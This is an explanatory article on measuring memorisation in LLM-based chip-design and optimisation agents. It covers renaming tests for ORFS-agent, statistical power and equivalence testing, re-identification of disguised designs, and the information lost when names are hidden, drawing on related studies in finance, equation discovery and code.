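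The right comparison depends on how the researchers picked the layouts for `obfs`. If they chose the lowest clock period, as in the ten repeats, the repeats are the fair comparison and renaming had no visible effect. If they chose the best combined result, the twenty runs are fairer and the renamed agent did about 1% worse than a typical run. As in the four-parameter test, the clock period for `obfs` falls steadily, from 1,316 after 5 rounds to 1,294 after 10, 1,278 after 20 and 1,272 after 30. This makes it more likely that they chose the lowest clock period, though it isn't proof.

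The budgets also differ slightly. The main twelve-parameter runs used 600 flow runs, or 24 rounds of 25, so the 25-round result for `obfs` is the closest match. The 30-round result used 150 more flow runs than the main runs. That advantage seems small, since F improved by only about half a percent between rounds 25 and 30, but it matters when the effect in question may be 1%.

### No difference found, or no difference?

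An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the name had no effect. Unsurprising data don't show that the name has no effect, because a very noisy experiment would give the same result even if the effect were large. If researchers ran one search under each name on this circuit, they would almost always find no significant difference.

An **equivalence test** reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest name effect they would ignore, and then test whether the data rule out larger effects in either direction. They can do this by calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking that all of it lies inside the margin. This corresponds to two one-sided tests, each with a 5% chance of a false pass. A noisy experiment produces a wide interval and fails, so a small experiment can no longer pass just because it had too little data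 to detect an effect.

The margin has to be chosen before the results are known, and it should be based on the improvement that the agent claims. With four parameters, the agent improved F by about 0.08. A margin of 1% of F is about 0.02, so it would allow recall to account for a quarter of that improvement. With twelve parameters, the improvement is about twice as large, and the same margin is roughly a ninth of it.

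With an assumed margin of 1%, the test would pass if the checkpoints in the four-parameter test were independent, because the 90% interval for the name effect would run from about −0.8% to +0.3%. If there was one search per name, the interval would run from about −4% to +4%, and the test would fail badly.

For the twelve-parameter test, one can treat the 30-round result as a single new run and compare it with the ten repeats. The 90% interval is then about −1.1% to +0.5%, which narrowly fails the two-sided test because the lower limit falls just outside the margin. But a check for memorisation only needs to rule out that the public name helped the agent by more than the margin, so a one-sided test is enough. The 30-round result passes that test comfortably, while the upper limit for the 25-round result is about 1%, right at the margin.

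With the ten repeats as the comparison, the twelve-parameter test gives reasonable evidence that any benefit from the name was below about 1%. This is the strongest conclusion the published numbers support. It assumes that the researchers selected the layouts for `obfs` and for the repeats by the same rule, and a comparison with the twenty further runs would weaken it.

### How many runs would be enough?

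A standard formula gives the number of searches needed under each name:

n = 15.7 × s²/d²

Here s is the run-to-run spread and d is the smallest effect the researchers want to detect, both as percentages. The constant comes from two common choices, a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both averages.

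With four parameters, the spread is 1.7%. To detect a 1% effect, the researchers would need

n = 15.7 × 1.7²/1² ≈ 45

searches under each name. With twelve parameters and a spread of 0.4%, the formula gives about 3. It is somewhat too optimistic for such small numbers, because three runs are not enough to estimate the spread itself, so five or six would be more sensible. Halving the effect to 0.5% quadruples both figures, to around 180 and 12.

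The same formula can be used to estimate what the actual test could have detected. With four parameters, six independent searches under each name would have had an 80% chance of detecting a name effect of about 2.8%. With one search under each name, the effect would have had to be almost 7% for the same chance of detection, which is considerably more than the agent gained from tuning.

An equivalence test takes slightly more runs than a test for a difference. If the name has no effect and the margin is 1%, the four-parameter setting needs about 50 searches under each name for an 80% chance of passing.

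The estimate for twelve parameters may be too low. In the twenty further runs, the middle half of the clock periods covers 51 picoseconds, which implies a spread of nearly 3%, more than twice that of the ten repeats. The published figures don't show which wirelength went with which clock period, so the spread of F in those runs is unknown. If the two measurements varied independently, the spread of F would be about 1.7%, and the twelve-parameter test would need as many searches as the four-parameter one. If they offset each other perfectly, the spread would be about 0.8%, and ten searches would be enough. The best plan would be to run five or six searches under each name, measure the spread of F, and then calculate how many more are needed.

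The test would mostly require computing time. Forty-five searches under each name, at 375 flow runs per search, come to 33,750 flow runs. In the paper's worked example, a round of 25 runs has a time limit of 30 minutes. If every round took that long, the whole test would take about four weeks on one machine like the researchers', with 112 virtual processors. Six searches under each name with twelve parameters would take about six days. Calls to the language model are cheap by comparison. Ghose and colleagues spent 48 dollars on them for all of their Claude 3.5 Sonnet experiments, including the failed runs.

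Anyone repeating the test with the public code should also check the budget, because the default is 6 rounds of 50 flow runs, according to the README, while the paper used up to 30 rounds of 25. The parameter-range file has entries for each combination of design and technology, so it would need a new entry for `obfs` with the same ranges as for IBEX.

In their slides, Ghose and colleagues list the randomness of the design tools as a threat to validity, and recommend fixing the random seeds, repeating important runs and showing the variation in the results. They repeated the runs for IBEX and should have done the same for the renamed circuit, `obfs`. Ten repeats with the same selection rule would have made the twelve-parameter comparison quite convincing.

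### How much success was there to explain?

A test for memorisation matters most where an agent does surprisingly well. The baseline table in Ghose and colleagues' paper contradicts their claim that even the worst of the ten repeats beat OR-AutoTuner, OpenROAD's automatic parameter tuner, on effective clock period.

| Setting | OR-AutoTuner, clock period only | OR-AutoTuner, both measurements | ORFS-agent, ten repeats |
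|---|---|---|---|
| 4 parameters | 1,252 ps | 1,264 ps | 1,275 to 1,309 ps |
| 12 parameters | 1,188 ps | 1,192 ps | 1,248 to 1,289 ps |

All ten repeats did worse than OR-AutoTuner in both settings. The claim is true only against the OR-AutoTuner runs that minimised wirelength and ignored the clock, which ended at 1,510 and 3,244 picoseconds.

The combined score, F, leads to the same conclusion. OR-AutoTuner reached 1.864 with four parameters and 1.751 with twelve, while the agent's main runs reached 1.939 and 1.812. Both had 375 flow runs with four parameters, but with twelve OR-AutoTuner had 1,000 and the agent had 600, so that comparison is less even.

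OR-AutoTuner is a numerical optimiser that has no prior information about IBEX and makes no use of a circuit's name. Even with the name visible, the agent did worse than OR-AutoTuner in both settings where the researchers later hid it, so any memory of IBEX clearly wasn't giving the agent a large advantage. This is arguably better evidence against a strong memorisation effect than the renaming test, but it can't exclude a weak one, since the agent might have done even worse without that memory.

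The agent beat OR-AutoTuner on IBEX in one setting, with four parameters and tools, where its F was 1.848 against OR-AutoTuner's 1.864. The researchers didn't run a renamed version of that setting, so the renaming test can't show whether memorisation contributed to the agent's success there.

The agent compares more favourably across all the circuits. With twelve parameters, it beat OR-AutoTuner on 12 of 24 measurements in the single-target runs, while using 40% fewer flow runs. Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik (2026) later summarised ORFS-agent as reaching equal quality in about 40% fewer iterations than Bayesian optimisation, the statistical method behind such tuners. That summary is more accurate than saying the agent produces better chips. A test that compares only the final layouts could therefore miss the agent's main advantage, its speed.

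### Where the test could not look

The first checkpoint came after 5 rounds, or 125 flow runs. By then, the agent tuning four parameters had achieved nearly nine-tenths of its 30-round improvement on `obfs`, so a head start from recall could have disappeared before the first measurement. The twelve-parameter search had achieved only about a fifth of its improvement by that point, so an early benefit would be easier to see there. But the ten repeats were measured only at the end of each search, so they don't show how much results normally vary at round 5.

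Running the test in ASAP7 also made a strong effect less likely, because the tuned IBEX settings that Jung and colleagues published are for SKY130HD and would be of limited use in ASAP7. A model that had memorised them perfectly might show a clear name effect in SKY130HD and none in ASAP7. Testing in both technologies would have been a useful check, because a name effect that appeared only where good settings were public would be hard to explain by anything except recall.

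The researchers did not test AES or JPEG. AES is a published encryption standard with many public implementations, so a model has probably seen more text about it than about IBEX. Even a hundred searches on IBEX would show only how the agent behaves on that circuit, so a fixed number of searches would be better divided among several circuits, provided each gets enough repeats to measure how much its results vary.

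The researchers also published no default run for `obfs`, so nobody can adjust the name effect for changes in the tools' own output. They renamed only one module, so a large change is unlikely, but even a small one could matter because the differences at issue are only around 1%.

The numbers are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The journal version adds figures for Kimi K2.5 but no renaming test for Claude Sonnet 4.6, its main model. Newer models may have been trained on the original paper, so we can't assume a reassuring result for the older model holds for them.

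## Can the model still tell which design it has?

Re-identification means that the model works out which public design it has even though the name is hidden. The agent can then recall the same settings in both versions of the test, and its scores will be similar. So if hiding the name doesn't change the scores, the model may remember nothing useful about the circuit, or it may have recognised the circuit without the name. The ORFS-agent test can't show which explanation is right, because the renamed circuit kept its technology name and almost all of its numbers.

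### The clues that renaming leaves

The technology name considerably narrows the set of possible designs. ASAP7 exists for research and teaching, and no factory makes chips in it, so nearly every circuit laid out in ASAP7 is a public benchmark or an academic project.

The circuit's size and speed further narrow down which design it could be. The table compares the renamed circuit with the three circuits that Ghose and colleagues used. The clock periods are approximate results after tuning.

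| Circuit in ASAP7 | Number of cells | Effective clock period |
|---|---|---|
| IBEX | 21,831 | 1,200 to 1,300 ps |
| AES | 17,693 | 440 ps |
| JPEG | 68,287 | 900 ps |
| `obfs` (renamed IBEX) | 21,728 to 22,015 | 1,270 ps |

In every reported run, the cell count of `obfs` is within 1% of IBEX's. Its area, about 2,700 square micrometres, also matches. Both figures are in the metrics files that the agent's program reads, so they could easily reach the model.

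The baseline quoted in the prompt is a more precise clue, since no other circuit is likely to have exactly the same default wirelength and clock period. Claude's October 2024 version predates the ORFS-agent paper, so it can't have learned these values from it, but a newer model could have.

A model may be able to identify the experiment, if not the circuit, from the parameter ranges. Ghose and colleagues let the clock tree cluster size vary from 10 to 40 and the cluster diameter from 80 to 120. A model that knows the paper might recognise the twelve ranges together, which would leave only three circuits to choose from. The cell count would then be enough to identify the circuit.

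An agent that reads the Verilog files also sees the circuit's structure. Every AES circuit must implement the same standard substitution table, which begins 63, 7c, 77 in hexadecimal. A script that renames every module and wire leaves those values unchanged, because changing them would break the circuit.

The model can benefit from these details without identifying the design by name, because it computes its reply from the whole prompt. Its training data may have included certain settings alongside ASAP7, 22,000 cells and a clock period near 1,300 picoseconds. It could then propose those settings without "IBEX" appearing anywhere in its reasoning.

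There is some evidence that models hold more information than their written answers show. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) trained a simple linear model on the hidden states of open language models, which are the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The linear model estimated statistics such as a county's unemployment rate or a company's total assets more accurately than the language models' own written answers did.

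### Recognising a problem from its results

The pattern of results is a clue to which design the model has, even when the prompt contains only numbers. Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 to optimise five mathematical functions that researchers often use to compare optimisers. The prompt never named the function and gave only lists of inputs, scaled from 0 to 1, with the function's value for each. The model had 120 evaluations to find the best point.

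The plain version of this experiment is thus already a test with the name hidden. Hu and colleagues also built a disguised version of each function. They shuffled the order of the inputs, replaced each input x with 1 − x at random half the time, and raised each input to a random power between 0.5 and 2. They transformed the output as well:

y′ = ay + b

Here a is a random number between 1/3 and 3, and b is between −10 and 10.

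The Ackley function shows why several changes were necessary. Its best point is at the centre, where every input is 0.5. Shuffling and flipping the inputs leaves the centre in place, so a model that had memorised the best point could still use it. The random powers move the best point to somewhere between roughly 0.25 and 0.75 on each axis, so the memorised answer is no longer correct.

The table shows results for Opus 5 when it proposed one point at a time and kept its earlier reasoning. Regret is the gap between the best value found and the best possible value, so zero is perfect. Each figure averages five runs. Hu and colleagues divided the regret on the disguised version by *a* to make the two versions comparable.

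| Function | Inputs | Regret, plain | Regret, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 2 | 0.0000004 | 0.000001 |
| Hartmann-3 | 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Hartmann-6 | 6 | 0.000002 | 0.024 |
| Ackley | 5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Rastrigin | 5 | 0 | 8.4 |

The disguise did not make the problems themselves much harder. A conventional Gaussian-process optimiser, which cannot have memorised famous functions, had a regret of 3.41 on the plain Ackley function and 3.48 on the disguised one.

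Hu and colleagues then searched the models' written reasoning for the moment when a model named the function. In the plain version, regret fell by several orders of magnitude around that moment. In the disguised version, the models sometimes still recognised the function, but regret fell much more slowly afterwards. Recognition still helped somewhat on Branin, whose three global optima are well documented.

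Some of the differences in the table are less reliable than they look. For the disguised Hartmann-6, the standard error is as large as the average regret, which for five runs means that one run accounts for practically all of the regret and the other four did almost perfectly. Ackley is much the same. The disguise clearly hurt performance across the runs only on Rastrigin.

The perfect scores on Ackley and Rastrigin evidently did not come from a habit of trying the centre. When each call began without the model's earlier reasoning, Opus 5 ended with an average regret of 8.8 on the plain Ackley function, and the other two models did worse, at about 15. The models seem to have needed a longer chain of reasoning to work out which function they had.

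Another result in the same paper may involve re-identification, although Hu and colleagues present it as a strength. One of their chemistry tasks scores proposed molecules by how closely they resemble the drug celecoxib, which the prompt doesn't name. Opus 5 got a perfect score in all five runs. Of the 33 other methods in the comparison, only one ever reached that level, and it too relies on a language model. A chemist who noticed which fragments scored well might also guess the drug, so this is a kind of skill, but it works only because the drug is already well known.

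A renamed chip design resembles the plain version of these functions because its numbers are unchanged. A chip design is probably harder to recognise from the results alone, because the five functions appear in many papers with their exact best points, whereas tuning data for IBEX is scarcer and noisier. However, the functions came without a platform name or a cell count, which could help a model identify a chip design.

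### Masked companies

Researchers in finance have tested re-identification more directly. When they test whether a language model can predict share prices from old news, the model may already have been trained on what happened next. Engelberg, Manela and colleagues address this by using a language model to replace names, dates, places and figures with placeholders such as `name_x`. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) reports that Engelberg's team found that masked text predicted returns about as well as the original text. This result is equivalent to a name effect near zero, and it is reassuring only if the masking worked.

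Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked company leaders' opening statements from earnings calls, in which a company discusses its latest results, and asked GPT-4o to name the company, the quarter and the year. They did the same with news headlines.

| Masked text | Company correctly named |
|---|---|
| Earnings calls of Apple, Meta and Microsoft | 100% |
| Earnings calls of Amazon | 85% |
| Earnings calls, large companies | 66% |
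| Earnings calls, medium companies | 41% |
| Earnings calls, small companies | 31% |
| A month of headlines, seven prominent technology companies | 70% |
| One headline, largest tenth of companies | 7.5% |

Dates were harder to identify. GPT-4o gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls, but for at most 7% of calls at each of the other six technology companies.

The figure for single headlines is weak evidence. It is five times the 1.4% expected from random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time. The earnings-call results are much more convincing, because a model that always named the same company could not get perfect scores for three different ones.

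GPT-4o could also name companies from headlines published after its training data ended. Given a month of these headlines, it was right 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the older ones. It can't have memorised the newer headlines, so it must have recognised the companies from general familiarity. Its training data didn't cover what happened next, so recognising a company doesn't always mean that a model can recall the outcome.

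Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tried a stronger disguise. They had GPT-4o reduce each headline to one sentence about its likely effect on the company, then masked that sentence. GPT-4o still named Apple in 46% of Apple's cases, but Nvidia in only 0.6% of Nvidia's. It could often identify the industry even when it could not name the company. This is a serious leak when predicting share prices, because the model's training data may include how the industry fared later. It would matter less in chip tuning, because a model that recognises a small processor core and applies what usually suits such cores is using general engineering knowledge.

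Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not a reliable alternative. When a system prompt instructed GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010, its judgments of whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% were still correct for 98% of later quarters. For quarters after its real training cutoff, its accuracy was 40%. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) concludes that neither masking nor instructions remove recall, and proposes measuring the bias instead of trying to eliminate it.

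### Correcting the name effect

If researchers can estimate how often the model recognises the renamed circuit, they can correct the name effect for it. Suppose the agent would score A on average without any recall, and recall adds T. Under the public name, the average is A + T. Under the new name, the model recognises the circuit in a share r of the runs and recalls as before, so the average is A + rT. The observed name effect is the difference:

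N = (A + T) − (A + rT) = (1 − r)T

The true effect is therefore

T = N/(1 − r).

With r = 0.8, an observed effect of 0.5% implies a true effect of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5%. This estimate is sensitive to r when r is high, and would be 1.7% at r = 0.7 and 5% at r = 0.9. If the model recognises the circuit every time (r = 1), the observed effect is zero however much the agent relies on recall.

The correction leaves an observed effect of zero unchanged, so researchers need to correct the limits of the confidence interval too. In the twelve-parameter ORFS-agent test, on the most favourable reading, any benefit from the name was below about 1%. The actual value of r for that test is unknown, but if it were 0.8, that limit would rise to 5%, more than half of the agent's improvement over the default settings.

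Re-identification also increases the number of searches needed by a factor of 1/(1 − r)², which is 25 when r = 0.8. With a run-to-run spread of 0.4%, detecting a true effect of 1% takes about 3 searches under each name if the model never recognises the circuit, and about 63 if r = 0.8. Removing a clue from the prompt is usually easier than running the extra searches.

The formula assumes that the model recognises the circuit early enough to get the full benefit. The models in the study by Hu and colleagues sometimes recognised a function only partway through. If late recognition preserves only a share k of the benefit, the formula becomes

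N = (1 − rk)T.

With r = 0.8 and k = 0.5, an observed 0.5% stands for only about 0.8%.

It also assumes that the model is no more likely to recognise the circuits it remembers best, which is probably false. For example, a test might use one famous circuit and one obscure one. The model always recognises the famous circuit, even when it is renamed, and recall adds 4% to the score. It never recognises the obscure circuit and has nothing to recall about it. The average true effect is 2%, but renaming changes neither score, so the observed effect is zero and the correction leaves it at zero. The finance results suggest that this worry is realistic, because GPT-4o recognised large companies most often and also recalled their share prices best. Over the last ten years of its training period, its average error was 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest. Researchers should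 therefore estimate r and N separately for each circuit. For a single circuit that always comes with the same clues, r may well be close to 0 or 1.

Wrong guesses cause the opposite error. If the model mistakes `obfs` for another processor and applies that processor's settings, its score under the new name falls and the name effect looks too large. The formula also doesn't account for any other way renaming lowers the score, such as by changing the tools' output.

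### Asking the model

The most direct check is to ask the model which public design it thinks it has. Researchers should ask after the last flow run, because asking earlier would tell the model that there is something to identify, and they should allow "I don't know" as an answer. They can then ask a fresh copy of the model that has seen only the opening prompt. If the fresh copy also names IBEX, the prompt alone is enough to identify the design, and researchers can remove the platform name, the baseline or the ranges one at a time to find which clue reveals it.

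Asking the model to name the design may miss some cases where it recognises it, since picking a name from a list is often easier than producing one. A list of options should include decoys that resemble the real design. A choice between IBEX, AES and JPEG would be too easy, because the cell count alone separates them. If the design is IBEX, other small processors, such as PicoRV32, make better decoys.

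The researchers also need to know how often the model would choose IBEX without recognising anything. They can find out by showing it several unpublished processors of similar size with the same list. If it picks IBEX for a share g of these and for a share c of the runs on the renamed IBEX, then c = r + (1 − r)g, and

r = (c − g)/(1 − g).

Suppose the list has ten names and the model picks IBEX in 55% of the renamed runs. If it otherwise guesses evenly, g is 0.1 and r is 0.5. But if it also answers IBEX for 30% of the unpublished processors, g is 0.3 and r is only about 0.36.

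Searching the reasoning traces, as Hu and colleagues did, doesn't require asking the model anything. It also shows when recognition happened, so researchers can compare the scores before and after. They should search for related words as well as the name, for example "lowRISC", the organisation that maintains IBEX. If the name appears because an old log line slipped through, the problem is the filter. Some providers don't release the full reasoning, which limits the method, but Kimi K2.5 returns its reasoning in a separate field. Ghose and colleagues log these traces and repeated the renaming test with that model, so they could search for "IBEX" without running the flow again.

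A correct guess shows that the disguise failed, but not that the agent gained anything from recognising the design. A wrong or missing guess shows much less because, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues put it, a test of memorisation sets only a lower bound on what the model knows. Another prompt might have elicited the name, or the clues might have led the model to remembered settings even though it couldn't name the design. They therefore warn against keeping only the cases in which the model failed to identify the company and treating those as clean. In a chip test, runs in which the model answered "I don't know" could still contain recall, so an estimate of r from the guesses is likely to be too low.

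## What else is lost when names are hidden?

The test can miss memorisation if an agent recognises a renamed design. Renaming can also lower the score of an agent that had memorised nothing, because names carry information that any engineer would use. An agent can tell from the name `fastmul` that the circuit multiplies, that it probably contains long chains of additions, and that those chains will limit the clock. If the design is called `blk7`, the agent has to find this out from flow runs. Researchers face the same problem when they replace the words of a planning puzzle with nonsense words, because the model then loses the meaning of the actions as well as the identity of the puzzle.

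### A slower search without names

In *AgentDSE*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that designs hardware for running neural networks. It writes a candidate design into a file, runs a simulator, reads the result and tries again, keeping notes as it goes. In the main experiments, the aim was a low energy-delay product (EDP), the energy a computation uses multiplied by the time it takes.

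One experiment used a single layer of ResNet50, a well-known image-recognition network, and gave the agent two versions of the task. One version had the usual files, with physical names and units. The other hid the parameter names and the physical metrics, so the agent saw only unlabelled integers. The table also includes DOSA, a conventional optimiser that searches using a model trained on simulations run in advance.

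| Optimiser | Best EDP (joule-cycles) | Simulator calls |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, full information | 7.70 | 29 |
| Agent, names and metrics hidden | 7.79 | 71 |
| DOSA | 7.75 | about 1,125, nearly all in advance |

The two designs differ by about 1%, and Wang and colleagues treat anything within 5% as a tie. Comparing only the final designs would have shown no effect, but hiding the names slowed the agent, which needed about 2.4 times as many simulator calls.

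Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to architectural reasoning, which is plausible. An agent that knows which number is a buffer size can rule out a design whose data won't fit in the buffer without using a call to test it. An agent that sees only integers has to learn the same rule from failures. But the agent may also have remembered roughly what a good design for such layers looks like, since ResNet50 is one of the most heavily studied networks in this field and the DOSA researchers had already used the same layers. Hiding everything at once removes both advantages, so the gap of 42 calls could come from architectural knowledge, recall or both.

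Two details suggest that the agent used general knowledge rather than recalling a finished design. It took 29 calls to reach its design, and it probably wouldn't have needed that many if it had remembered the result. On another ResNet50 layer, the agent with full information ended at an EDP of 88.0 while DOSA reached 37.4, so it evidently hadn't memorised a good solution for that layer. Neither detail rules out a vaguer memory that only shortens the search.

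A better test would repeat both versions on a layer with unusual, unpublished dimensions. The parameter names would mean just as much there, so a gap due to knowledge should stay about the same size, while a gap due to recall should mostly disappear.

The experiment also covers only one layer, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and they give a single figure for each version. The agent decides when to stop, so the number of calls could vary a good deal between repeats. The factor of 2.4 is best treated as a sign that names can matter a lot for speed, rather than as an estimate of their usual effect.

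### When the name describes the answer

The sharpest drop comes from equation discovery, where the task is to find the equation behind measurements of something that changes over time. In *LLM-ACES*, Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Qwen3-32B on ODEBench, a public collection of 63 such problems. In each of 100 rounds, the model received its best equation so far, along with that equation's error, and proposed new ones. They then repeated the test on an anonymised version that replaced the names of systems and variables with generic labels such as `x0` and `x1` and removed all subject-specific vocabulary.

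The model recovered 17 of the 63 equations exactly when it was given the names, but only 2 when they were hidden. Its error fell almost to zero within a few rounds with the names, but stalled at around 10⁻⁴ without them. This error is the squared difference between prediction and truth, divided by the squared size of the true values, so 10⁻⁴ means the predictions were typically off by about 1%.

Abhyankar and colleagues read this as a sign of extensive recall. The drop from 17 to 2 is far too large to be chance, but some names in ODEBench also describe the problem in enough detail to almost give its equation, as these examples show (x′ is the rate at which x changes).

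| Name in ODEBench | Equation |
|---|---|
| Falling object with air resistance | x′ = 9.81 − 0.0021175x² |
| Population growth with carrying capacity | x′ = 0.79x(1 − x/74.3) |
| Chen-Lee attractor | x₀′ = 5x₀ − x₁x₂, x₁′ = −10x₁ + x₀x₂, x₂′ = −3.8x₂ + x₀x₁/3 |

A physics student who has never seen ODEBench could write down the form of the first equation from its name, because gravity speeds the object up and drag grows with the square of the speed. The student could then estimate the drag coefficient from the measurements. A scientist would want the system to use this kind of general knowledge. Nobody could derive the Chen-Lee equations from the name, so a model that gets them from the name must remember them, but it may remember them from a textbook on chaos rather than from the benchmark.

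If recall explains the drop, the losses should be concentrated among names like "Chen-Lee attractor", whereas if the names mainly helped by describing the physics, the losses should be among the descriptive ones. A more direct test would keep the names and change the numbers. For example, if the new data come from a population with a carrying capacity of 120, a model that keeps the form of the equation and fits 120 is using knowledge, but one that proposes 74.3, the benchmark's original value, has clearly memorised the benchmark.

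The stalled error is weaker evidence than the count of recovered equations, because a complicated formula can fit the points closely without having the right form. In the main comparison, where all problems were anonymised, GPT-4o-mini working alone reached a median error of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the measurements it had seen. But none of its equations had the right form, and from a new starting point its median error was 3.45, worse than predicting zero everywhere.

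The anonymised problems are also solvable. Abhyankar and colleagues' method lets a language model narrow the search, then collects extra measurements where the candidate equations disagree. It recovered all the equations in 38 of the 63 anonymised systems, while a search that collected extra data but used no language model did so in 28. So the stall shows how poorly a model guesses equations on its own from a fixed set of numbers. The model probably made some of the 15 lost recoveries from memory, but the experiment can't show how many.

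### Replacing the names in program code

Program code allows a cleaner test, because a computer runs a program the same way whatever its variables are called. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) replaced the names in two public collections of Python code. ClassEval contains realistic classes with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contests, where most names are one or two letters long.

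Hiding names clearly removed meaning when models were asked to summarise code. GPT-4o described a Minesweeper game correctly under its original names, but without them it narrated the code line by line and never mentioned the game. Its score for summarising whole classes in ClassEval fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On LiveCodeBench, where the original names carried little information, it fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. A score can thus fall by about 29 points on a task where hiding the names removes much of the information needed for the answer.

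Le and colleagues then asked four models to predict what a program would output. Names shouldn't matter for this task, so the researchers interpret a drop in performance when names are hidden as a sign that models use names to retrieve memorised answers. The table shows their results averaged over the four models.

| Names in the code | ClassEval, correct at first attempt | LiveCodeBench, correct at first attempt |
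|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholders such as `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Hard-to-read strings of similar characters | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from another field, such as medicine | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading, such as `compute_max` for a sum | 81.1% | 87.2% |

All four replacements removed the original names completely, but on LiveCodeBench they lowered scores by between 3 and 14 points. The drops should have been about the same if the only harm came from losing a cue for recall. The hard-to-read strings lowered scores the most in both collections, probably because the model confused one variable with another. For a chip test, this is a reason to avoid names that differ only in a long run of digits.

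The smallest drop is a rough upper limit on how many points recall could explain, provided the replacement names didn't themselves help the model. That limit is about 3 points on LiveCodeBench and 2 on ClassEval. The ClassEval figure is very uncertain because the test used only 37 programs, each worth 2.7 points.

Le and colleagues also tested for recall directly by giving the programs new inputs that changed the correct outputs, then counting how often a model still gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so for 13 programs with the original names, 5 with hard-to-read names and 2 with misleading ones. This is good evidence that GPT-4o had memorised some of the programs and that the names helped trigger recall.

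The drop in score is a poor measure of this recall. With misleading names, GPT-4o almost stopped repeating old outputs, yet its score on the original inputs fell by only 0.6 points, apparently because it could work out most of the answers it had memorised. DeepSeek V3 never repeated an old output on LiveCodeBench, but hard-to-read names still lowered its score by 7.5 points.

Original names can also hurt performance. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tested whether models could recognise which algorithm a piece of code implements. With names hidden, the models missed 4 to 5 percentage points more of the true cases. But the algorithms they did report were correct more often, by 5 points for a GPT model and 17 for Mixtral, possibly because a method called "sort" no longer misled them when it did something else. So if hiding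 names barely changes a score, a benefit from memorisation could be offsetting the harm from misleading names.

### Deleting details from the ORFS-agent prompt

In a related experiment on IBEX in ASAP7, Ghose and colleagues deleted parts of the prompt instead of renaming the circuit. They removed the details of the circuit or of the manufacturing technology, the sentence that casts the model as a chip-design expert, or the guidance on the parameters. The table shows the runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned twelve parameters, targeting both measurements. F is again the combined score (2 for the default layout, lower is better).

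| Deleted from the prompt | WL (µm) | ECP (ps) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 102,205 | 1,260 | 1.812 |
| Expert role | 102,934 | 1,267 | 1.824 |
| Parameter guidance | 103,848 | 1,278 | 1.840 |
| Circuit details | 104,782 | 1,280 | 1.849 |
| Technology details | 105,210 | 1,275 | 1.849 |

Deleting the circuit details made F about 2% worse, a fifth of the agent's improvement over the default settings. Deleting the technology details made F worse by the same amount, and the loss of ordinary knowledge easily explains that result. An agent that doesn't know the technology can't judge whether a clock period of 1,300 picoseconds is fast or slow. The drop from deleting the circuit details may therefore not reflect lost recall of IBEX either.

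The parameter guidance is a useful control because it is at most a weak clue to the circuit's identity. Deleting it still reduced the agent's performance about three-quarters as much as deleting the circuit details did. The agent seems to do somewhat worse whenever it has less information.

These are single runs, so noise could account for part of the pattern. Deleting the circuit or technology details gave a result no worse than the worst of the ten repeats with the full prompt, which ranged from 1.825 to 1.849. The runs with a single target are more convincing. When the agent minimised only the clock period, it reached 1,301 picoseconds without the circuit details and 1,296 without the technology details, while the worst of twenty runs with the full prompt reached 1,294. If the deletion made no difference, a new run would be worse than all twenty only about one time in 21.

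Ghose and colleagues also list results for Kimi K2.5 without the role and without the guidance, but these add no separate evidence. In each column, the Kimi figures equal the Claude figures multiplied by a constant (0.981 for wirelength), which would not happen if the runs were independent.

The "both removed" row in the paper's table of deletions cannot be read as the effect of deleting text. All six of its numbers, including a wirelength of 114,576 and a clock period of 1,287, are identical to the paper's main results for IBEX with four parameters and no tools. The runs are too noisy for six measurements to match by accident. Either someone copied the wrong row, or the "both removed" runs also had eight fewer parameters and no tools. The row would give an F of 1.939, a loss of 7%, but that loss is not evidence that the agent depends heavily on knowing what it is working on.

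Deleting circuit details is also a harsher change than renaming the circuit. The renamed circuit, `obfs`, reached an F of 1.830 after 30 rounds, about 1% better than the run without circuit details. This comparison is only suggestive, because the budgets differed slightly and the noise is about as large as the difference. Still, a test for memorisation should delete information about the circuit only when it can't be replaced.

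### Plausible names and decoys

The easiest way to preserve meaning is to choose a new name that conveys the same general information. For `fastmul`, that could be `opal_mult`, which still indicates that the circuit is a multiplier. A replacement for IBEX is less obvious because the name, which refers to a wild goat, doesn't describe the design. But a model familiar with the project will associate the name with a small 32-bit processor, so a fair replacement would be something like `cpu32_lite`.

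Finance researchers face the same choice when they hide company names. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) warns that replacing names with placeholders, or paraphrasing the text around them, can remove useful content along with the details that prompt recall. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes swapping identifying details for similar ones from another text, so the result still reads like a normal document.

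Testing both a plausible name and a meaningless one separates the loss of recall from the loss of information about the design. In an invented example, the agent improves on the default settings by 14% under `fastmul`, 13% under `opal_mult` and 10% under `blk7`. A test using only `blk7` would show a name effect of 4 points. But 3 of those points disappear only when the name no longer identifies the circuit as a multiplier, which leaves at most 1 for recall of `fastmul` itself. That last point could be an underestimate, because a more informative name also makes the design easier to re-identify.

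A **decoy name** is the name of a different public design. It is most useful for studying the agent's choices, because a model that recalls settings by name should start with the other design's settings. Suppose the best published core utilisation is 62% for `fastmul` and 48% for another public multiplier, `boothmul`. The researchers run the `fastmul` circuit under three names and record the average utilisation the agent chooses in the first batch, before any results come back.

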